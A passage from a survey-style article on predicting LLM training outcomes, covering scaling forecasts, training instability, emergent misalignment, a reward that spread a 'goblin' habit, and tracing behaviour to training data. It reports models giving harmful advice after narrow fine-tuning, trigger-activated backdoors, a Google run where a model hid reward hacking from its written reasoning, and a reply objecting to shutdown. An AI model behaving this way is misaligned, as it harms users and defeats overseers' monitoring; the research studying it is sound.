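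Researchers also disagree about how well a model's loss predicts its abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss and pretraining data have the same abilities, even when their sizes or designs differ, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently. Differences in pretraining data may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, since the earlier pretraining runs that differed only in seed had similar losses and still generalised very differently after fine-tuning.

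Post-training adds more uncertainty because it can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly and because teams do it differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* observes that two teams can spend the same budget and produce very different models.

### Sudden gains in ability

The hardest skills to forecast are what researchers call emergent abilities, at which small models fail completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. Krajewski and colleagues summarise two explanations from earlier work. One is that the jumps are often artefacts of the scoring method. The other is that some are real and occur when a model's loss falls below a threshold.

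Simple arithmetic shows how scoring can produce a jump. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right and has the same chance of success, p, at each step. It then completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by only a tenth, but success on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.90 would probably score zero, so a developer could easily conclude that it had no ability. If she measured each step, she would see steady progress. The Delphi models showed a somewhat similar pattern. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, their benchmark scores stayed near chance while the probabilities they assigned to correct answers improved smoothly.

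This explains how smooth improvement can look sudden, but not why accuracy per step improves or how large a model must be to reach 0.99. It also assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite evidence that performance on some tasks still jumps on smoother measures. Individual networks also really did jump in the earlier experiment with long addition, even though the average over many seeds rose smoothly.

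The choice of measure also makes no difference to someone who needs the whole task done. An assistant that completes 0.5 per cent of 50-step jobs is not useful, while one that completes 60 per cent may be. If the model can do harm with the ability, a safety team needs to know before training when that increase will happen.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to measure small models that score almost zero. They give the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution. In the 50-step example, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 per step that receives the first 40 steps has to complete only 10 more, and its chance of success rises from 0.5 to 35 per cent. The researchers test each model with different amounts of help and fit a single curve to model size and help together. They then use the curve to predict how a larger model will do with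 no help.

Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs were used to forecast the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³. The forecast with hints was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 per cent, while a standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Over several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the standard method used two small models to predict that a larger one would score near 100 per cent. The larger model scored 12 per cent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

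The method needs a worked solution to every problem, and only the Delphi models came from a series designed for this kind of forecast. Chance also affects the accuracy of the forecasts. When the researchers used one random seed for each size of Delphi model instead of all the available ones, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Even so, these results indicate that developers can foresee some sudden gains if they know which skill to measure, although they may not think to measure a skill that no model has yet shown.

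### Instability in training

A forecast is of little use if the run breaks down. The simplest example has one parameter x and a loss of (λ/2)x², where λ is the curvature of the loss. The slope at x is λx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature λ of 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as at the start. Training diverges whenever ηλ is greater than 2.

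The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest curvature is called its sharpness. Simon and colleagues describe experiments that trained networks by gradient descent on all their data at once. Sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate and the simple example becomes unstable, and then hovered at or just above that value. This behavior, called the edge of stability, occurred in three types of network and at several learning rates. Lowering the learning rate therefore does not give a lasting safety margin, because it raises the threshold and the network then moves into a sharper region.

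Networks can stay at the edge because their curvature can change during training, as a second small example shows. Let the loss be ½yx², so the curvature in the x direction is y, and let training adjust both x and y. The slope with respect to y is x²/2, so every step lowers y, and large swings in x lower it faster. With a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values of x = 1 and y = 21, the swings grow for ten steps. By then y has fallen below 20, and the swings begin to shrink. In real networks, the oscillations similarly push training towards flatter regions.

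This theory makes accurate quantitative predictions, but nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Researchers have also not yet fully extended the theory to the small batches of data and more complicated update rules used to train large language models.

In large runs, the loss sometimes jumps, which developers call a loss spike. To make spikes less likely, they can raise the learning rate gradually at the start, as Marin does for the first 10 per cent of a Delphi run. They can also cap the size of each gradient, a method called clipping, or choose a lower learning rate. If a spike does not subside, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, losing the computing time spent since then, and continue with different batches or a lower learning rate. They can do all this without knowing what caused the spike.

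Recognising a failing run early would save money. Zhao, Li and colleagues compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar ones that did not. When failure was 2 per cent of the training budget away, the best language models ranked a failing run as more at risk than a healthy one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41 per cent of failures. This excludes a monitor that used the same measurement by which the researchers had identified many of the failures. The monitors relied on ordinary training logs. Measurements such as sharpness might give earlier warning, but the experiment did not test this.

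### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Theory has already replaced some trial and error in choosing the learning rate. The best learning rate for a small network is often too high for a wide one, which has many neurons in each layer. For example, a final layer might add up the outputs of n neurons, each equal to 1 and multiplied by its own weight. If the error signal is 1, a step of gradient descent changes every weight by the learning rate, η, in the same direction, so the total changes by ηn. With a learning rate of 0.01, the total changes by 1 for 100 neurons and by 100 for 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by the number of neurons keeps the change the same at any width.

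Other layers need different corrections. Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, gives a rule for each type of layer, based on an analysis of what happens as networks become infinitely wide. Simon and colleagues report that under every rule that avoids both explosion and trivial behaviour, the patterns that neurons respond to either hardly change during training or continue to develop. Developers usually want them to develop, and muP ensures this. In an experiment with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under muP.

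Choosing a learning rate on a small model and transferring it to a large one can save a great deal of money. Suppose the small model costs a thousandth as much to train as the large one. Trying 100 learning rates on the small model costs a tenth as much as one full run, whereas trying them on the large model would cost as much as 100 full runs. Krajewski and colleagues used a simplified form of muP to transfer a learning rate from a small model to models with up to 17 billion parameters.

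The developer still has to find the right value for the small model by trial and error. The theory also concerns extremely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well at practical widths. Lourie, Cho and colleagues suggest that many methods of transfer work because large models are less sensitive to their settings. If so, muP may be only part of the reason transfer works. But lower sensitivity would not explain why the best learning rate changed with model size under the standard rules and stayed the same under muP, so muP probably does contribute. Its success is among the better evidence for the diagnosis, because engineers who understood one aspect of training no longer had to repeat an expensive search for every new model size.

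### A proposed theory of training

Simon and colleagues consider muP an early piece of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is coming:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, networks without the fixed nonlinear function in each neuron tend to learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and real networks also often learn simpler functions before complicated ones.
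- Very large networks can be easier to analyse than small ones, just as the laws of gases ignore individual molecules. The analysis behind muP is an example.
- Simple laws describe some aggregate measurements, including loss and sharpness.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some settings. In many cases, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, leaves training almost unchanged.
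- Different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The evidence from laws and settings is the most useful to engineers because it already helps them plan large runs. The networks that can be solved exactly are much simpler than a language model, and no general method yet covers networks that are both deep and fully nonlinear. The evidence of similarity is also weaker than it appears, since Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it can depend on how researchers measure similarity.

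One objection is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks have revealed regularities that earlier researchers could not have seen, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. To the objection that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with language models, they answer that partial theories such as muP are useful long before anyone can explain a whole model. Others say that the real need is for a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that one is necessary, but they think researchers also need to know how networks learn from the data.

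A newer objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Proponents of theory reply that theory is already useful, that experts will probably work alongside AI for some time, and that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. The point about oversight is the strongest. The forecasts by Zhao, Li and colleagues show that AI models can already predict the effects of some training changes, but such a prediction does little to help a human supervisor judge when to trust it.

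Stein and Raidl are less hopeful about how much a theory could explain, because small differences at the start of training can grow. They give the example of a ball on the ridge of a roof. A tiny push decides which side of the house it lands on, though an observer can still predict that it will end up on the ground. Many training runs may be similar, with a predictable final loss and an unpredictable choice between two rules that fit the data equally well. Both papers could then be right, since Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict averages and other aggregate statistics.

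Their theory is not meant to track every parameter or guarantee worst-case behaviour, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. It also would not by itself explain what a model's internal features mean, which they leave to interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. They compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and a third level, covering a model's abilities, personality and goals, to psychology. OpenAI might have used a successful theory at the level of physics to set the learning rate for its April 2025 update, but probably not to predict that the update would make GPT-4o flatter its users.

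## How training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere

A forecast of a model's average loss is little help in predicting which habits the model will pick up. A developer who trains a model on one kind of task usually wants its behaviour to change on similar tasks and nowhere else, but she has limited control over how far the change spreads. The flattery that followed OpenAI's April 2025 update was a mild example. In other cases, training a model on a narrow set of examples changed its behaviour in unrelated conversations.

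### Why a lesson spreads

A language model uses largely the same parameters to write code, give medical advice and chat. When training adjusts them to improve its answers in one context, its answers in other contexts can change too.

A model with three parameters can show how training in one context changes behaviour in another. Suppose its output is s + a in conversations about coding and s + b in conversations about medicine, and all three parameters start at 0. A developer wants an output of 1 for coding, and trains the model only on coding conversations, with a loss of ½(s + a − 1)². The slope of the loss is the same for s and a, so gradient descent raises them equally until each is ½. The coding output is now 1, but the medical output has also risen from 0 to ½, because both outputs include s.

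For a small training step in any model, the change in some other output f is roughly

change in f ≈ −η ∇L · ∇f

where η is the learning rate, ∇L the slope of the training loss and ∇f the slope of the other output. On the first step of the example, the medical output rises by η and the coding output by 2η. An engineer could calculate this for a real network, but only for outputs she had thought to check, and the slopes change as training continues.

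The loss doesn't determine how far the lesson should extend. The lesson would apply only to coding with s = 0 and a = 1, and fully to medicine with s = 1 and a = 0. Both fit the training data perfectly, so this is another case of underspecification. The developer could add medical examples with a correct output of 0. Gradient descent would then end at s = ⅓, a = ⅔ and b = −⅓, which is right for both subjects. But if the model also answers legal questions, with an output of s + c, that output will have risen to ⅓, and tests on coding and medicine would not reveal the change.

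### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a stranger case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues or encourages things its developers did not intend. They call this effect emergent misalignment because it goes far beyond the training examples.

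The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), it was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, it was 6 per cent. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though it would be alarming in any commercial chatbot.

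Two control groups helped to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes apparently didn't either. Insecure code alone therefore did not seem to be enough to cause misalignment. The cause might be what the examples implied about the assistant, since writing flawed code is helpful when the user wants to study it but malicious when the assistant slips it into the user's program.

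Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that these models behaved normally without the trigger but became strongly misaligned when it appeared. A tester who did not know the trigger would have had little chance of finding the fault.

The researchers found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked AI-safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and Owain Evans, a co-author, said that respondents found the real ones highly surprising. This is reasonable evidence that experts did not expect the effect. Predicting it without seeing it on a list would presumably have been even harder.

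### Explanations from inside the models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity. They first produced the same effect by fine-tuning the model on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. The researchers then used a tool to separate the model's activity into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning.

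One feature controlled misalignment more strongly than any other. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over insecure code, so strengthening the villain lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. The villain also does many other bad things, and these become more likely too. In the three-parameter model, the villain is part of s.

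Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. The team rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for giving inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and contains no text to imitate. Its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. The model probably already had this persona, and the reward made it more prominent.

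*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests instead that fine-tuning on insecure code damages whatever normally restrains GPT-4o's answers. In one of its tests, the unmodified GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned model's replies as far more likely than its own to have come from a human. But Wang and colleagues experimented with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, but became broadly misaligned only after they fine-tuned it on wrong answers, so missing restraints alone don't explain the broad misalignment.

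Models trained on different data seem to partly share the mechanism. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Three attention heads were among the five most closely associated with misalignment in every version. Replacing the contributions of each version's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial version and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports version, but only from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical one. The heads therefore help to cause misalignment, but more than half of the medical version's misaligned answers did not depend on them.

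Schreiber and Goldstein put more emphasis on the training process. They fine-tuned models on insecure code for about 40 steps and saved checkpoints along the way. In one run, the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8, and misalignment appeared only afterwards. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. They conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long. The idea of a villainous character is compatible with this, but it doesn't explain why the character appears so late.

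Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues note that some attribute the effect to a misaligned persona, others to the intent that the data imply, and others to the training process. The evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of data, models and settings, so nobody has been able to compare them fairly.

### How far the effect holds

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but not consistently in other models. They trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three did so with only one. Both of the consistent models had more than 200 billion parameters, which suggested that size might be a condition for the effect.

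The 3-billion-parameter model used by Haseeb and Tahir shows that narrow fine-tuning does not cause broad misalignment in every model. Insecure code is probably a weak trigger. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London got higher rates of misalignment from bad medical, financial and sports advice than from insecure code. But the effect of insecure code does recur in other large models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after training on it in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. Better pretraining data did not give much protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one whose developers had added more text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

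Published rates of misaligned answers are hard to compare, because they depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. The judge can also mistake a confused answer for a malicious one. To reduce these problems, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with similar overall rates sometimes behaved badly in very different ways, so an engineer can't tell from the overall rate alone which behaviours to guard against.

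Ordinary tests can miss these changes in behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with harmless chat. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resemble the coding data, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Like the medical examples in the three-parameter model, the harmless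 chat had corrected the behaviour on the usual test questions but left some of it elsewhere.

One of the original control groups had the same problem. When Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational examples that a question was for educational purposes, they found significant misalignment. Openly asking for insecure code in the training examples had therefore limited where misalignment appeared, but had not prevented it. This weakens the argument that the implied intent determines whether a model becomes misaligned.

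Attempts to undo the effect can also look more successful than they are. Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred correct examples nearly eliminated misalignment on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and some still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data.

Looking inside the model could plausibly have given testers a reason to keep checking for misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while their tests still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found that 5 per cent insecure code was enough to produce misaligned answers in the Python format. The two teams used different mixtures, so the feature may not have been responding to the same fault.

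### Forecasting misalignment before training

After discovering the effect, researchers tried to predict where it would occur. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more useful problem of predicting whether a dataset will cause bad behaviour at all. It collects more than 5,000 cases from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy. A forecaster has to estimate the chance that training a given model on a given dataset will make a given behaviour significantly more common.

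When asked directly, leading AI models were poor at forecasting the effects of training. Seventeen models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on how well they ranked the cases by risk, where guessing would score 0.5. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves did slightly worse than chance.

A system built to make these predictions reached 0.80, even though it had to predict the behaviour of stronger models and the effects of datasets it had not seen. One AI model reads the dataset and reports how it might corrupt the target model. Another then rates how strongly the data push towards each type of bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often each behaviour appeared in earlier training runs and how the target model behaves before training.

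The formula relied mostly on the highest of the ratings, whichever behaviour it was for. Chen and colleagues included this number because earlier work had suggested that a broad persona, rather than similarity of topic, drives the effect. So an explanation found after the event seems to have helped with later forecasts, as we would expect if the diagnosis is right. But the experiment doesn't show how much that explanation helped, because the formula was also based on the results of many earlier training runs.

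The system is not yet reliable enough to approve a dataset. On a set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, it was right 69.7 per cent of the time. It also needs to be told which behaviour to look for, and it measures behaviour by multiple-choice answers. When the researchers used its ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real chat dataset, models trained on the rest usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes screening training examples another way, by measuring how far each one would move a model's internal activity towards an unwanted trait.

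Chen and colleagues tested only training by imitation, where someone can read the examples beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the examples during training, so a developer can inspect only the tasks and the reward beforehand. Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, has begun to address this. Its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

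### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how such a reward spread a harmless habit through several of the company's products. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company began to check the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

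The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

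The prompt only partly explained this, since the habit had been growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

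OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. It tracked the words during training and found that their use had increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 to 3 per cent with the prompt, they might triple from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent without it.

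Reused text probably spread the habit further, because OpenAI trains models partly on outputs from earlier training. If the reward makes goblins more common in those outputs, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them even more. The imitation data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with reused text spreading the habit, although OpenAI doesn't report training a model without that text to test it.

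OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI gave Codex an instruction as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when they are clearly relevant.

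OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs and rewards, and mentions no study of the network's internals. Engineers can therefore sometimes trace a surprising behaviour to its source without a theory of how the model works. This case was easier because the symptom was a word, which a computer can count exactly, and because OpenAI could look up how each reward had scored it. A gradual increase in deception would be much harder to measure. The comparison identified the responsible reward but didn't explain why the behaviour spread so far beyond the prompt under which it was rewarded. Someone could have used the same method to find the reward's bias before training, but only if they had thought to check how it scored mentions of goblins.

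### A penalty on written reasoning

Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. As a result, what the model wrote about its actions diverged from what it did.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report on a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. As training went on, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often in its reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. A developer who looked only at the first figure would think the penalty had worked. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning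 them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so someone who relied on the reasoning to reveal shortcuts would have missed a larger share of them by the end.

In a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, and again nobody had to interpret the network's internal activity to get it.

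Unlike the goblins, this effect was foreseeable, because Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without saying so. The reasoning was exposed to the penalty by an ordinary error in setting up the training, which a better theory of neural networks would not have prevented. But knowing how earlier models had responded to such a penalty gave engineers a reason to check the solutions when mentions of shortcuts declined.

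## Tracing faults to training data

When an ordinary program crashes, it usually prints a stack trace, a list of the routines that were running at the time. A programmer can start at the line that failed and work back to the cause. A trained model provides no equivalent. Training data attribution is an attempt to supply one by estimating which training examples produced a given behaviour.

Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, explain why tracing a wrong output back through the calculation doesn't identify the faulty training data. They imagine a developer, Alice, whose classifier mistakes a car for an animal because a faulty script labelled all five cars in her training data as animals. The output depends on every parameter, and the parameters depend on every training example, so tracing leads her to the whole dataset. She then tries changing one label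 at a time and retraining, but the other wrong labels preserve the mistake. Chakarov and colleagues compare this to an election won by 56 votes to 45, where no single voter decided the result. Alice could change labels in groups, but even 100 examples can form more than 10³⁰ groups.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it. For a dataset of a million examples, that would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result using only the model that already exists:

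θ₋ⱼ − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ(θ)

Here θ stands for the trained parameters, θ₋ⱼ for the parameters that training would have reached without example j, and n for the number of examples. ∇ℓⱼ(θ) is the slope of the loss on example j with respect to each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each slope of the average training loss changes as each parameter changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. With one parameter, H is the curvature of the loss, and multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by that curvature, so removing an example moves the parameter less when the loss curves more steeply.

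Suppose the whole model is one number, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each example x. Training ends at the mean, which is 4. The slope of the loss on the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1, so the estimated effect of removing 10 is

(1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2

The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5.

The estimate is too small because the formula takes the rate at which θ starts to change when 10 loses a little of its weight, and applies that rate until the weight reaches 0. θ actually changes faster as the weight falls, because the other four numbers make up a growing share of the total weight. With a million numbers the error would be negligible, since removing one would hardly affect the total weight.

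More data does not solve the problem for a large neural network. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum from which the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. For example, the earlier network that computes b × a × x fits its data equally well whenever a × b = 6. Its loss is flat along that curve, so its Hessian has no inverse. Engineers can adjust the Hessian so that it has one, but the formula then estimates something slightly different from the effect of removing the example. The true effect is also hard to measure, because retraining with another seed changes the model too.

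To estimate the effect on a particular behaviour f, such as the probability of a certain answer, an engineer multiplies the parameter change by the slope of f:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ

This resembles the earlier formula for how a training step in one context changes an output in another, but it also accounts for curvature. Some methods leave out the Hessian to save computing power and compare only the two slopes.

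### Scaling up to language models

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes approximations that made influence functions usable on a model of that size. Earlier work had stopped at hundreds of millions of parameters. In one test, the researchers looked for the pretraining texts that had most increased the probability of a reply in which the model objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the top texts dealt with related themes, such as survival and AI systems with humanlike emotions.

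A small fraction of the training texts accounted for most of the influence, but each text had only a small effect. The texts ranked most influential for the largest model look like plausible sources of its reply, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Anthropic studied only pretrained models and left fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for later.

A better test is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and check that the behaviour changes more than it does after removing the same number at random. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses this test and a second one, which involves 100 training runs, each on a different half of the data. If the influence scores are good, the total score of the examples in each half should predict which runs end with a lower loss on a given passage. Both tests take a lot of compute. *Data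 Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats retraining from scratch as the true measure of influence, but relies mainly on a test that takes less compute and estimates the effect of adding the selected examples.

### Comparison with text search

Researchers often test attribution methods on facts, because they can tell which documents state a fact. They usually compare the methods with BM25, a keyword search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 requires no access to the model.

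BM25 often outperforms methods that use a model's gradients. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a test with 6,708 training examples, with ten supporting each query. On two models of about 1 billion parameters, BM25 placed 78 and 86 per cent of the supporting examples in its top 50. The gradient methods found between 5 and 23 per cent.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and tested whether they could trace each fact to the documents that taught it. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK identified the right document about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing.

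Part of the problem was that only a few words in each document stated the fact, and the methods averaged over all of them. The usual loss also gives little weight to the most useful words, because its slope contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. A word predicted with 99 per cent confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it would without that factor. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one case, the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method rose from 1 to 100 per cent. The change in loss also helped on an older benchmark of real facts. When the researchers removed the documents that one of the best methods ranked highest and retrained the model, the two changes together increased the fall in accuracy from 30 to 46 per cent.

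But the documents that state a fact may not explain why a model can answer questions about it correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and without many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The second model must have learned many of the answers from less direct evidence, which a search for the stated fact would miss.

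Attribution was still unreliable for the facts that did depend on the removed sentences. At most 26 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For grammar, tested on a model trained on different text, the best method reached 86 per cent on sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30 per cent on sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", where BM25 reached 100 per cent. An engineer who wants to know where a model learned a false statement should probably start with text search.

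### Faults spread over many examples

Text search is much less useful when the fault and its cause have few words in common, as when training on bad career advice leads a model to give harmful answers about other subjects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tried to trace this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45 per cent of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. They used several methods to choose a fifth of the examples to remove, and for each method they retrained the model with 12 combinations of starting values and data order.

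| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The influence scores contain information, since removing examples from opposite ends of the ranking gave results about 15 points apart. Removing the examples that a separate AI classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. But when half the training examples were good advice, the classifier worked about as well as the influence scores. Information about how the model learns was therefore most useful when all the examples looked bad.

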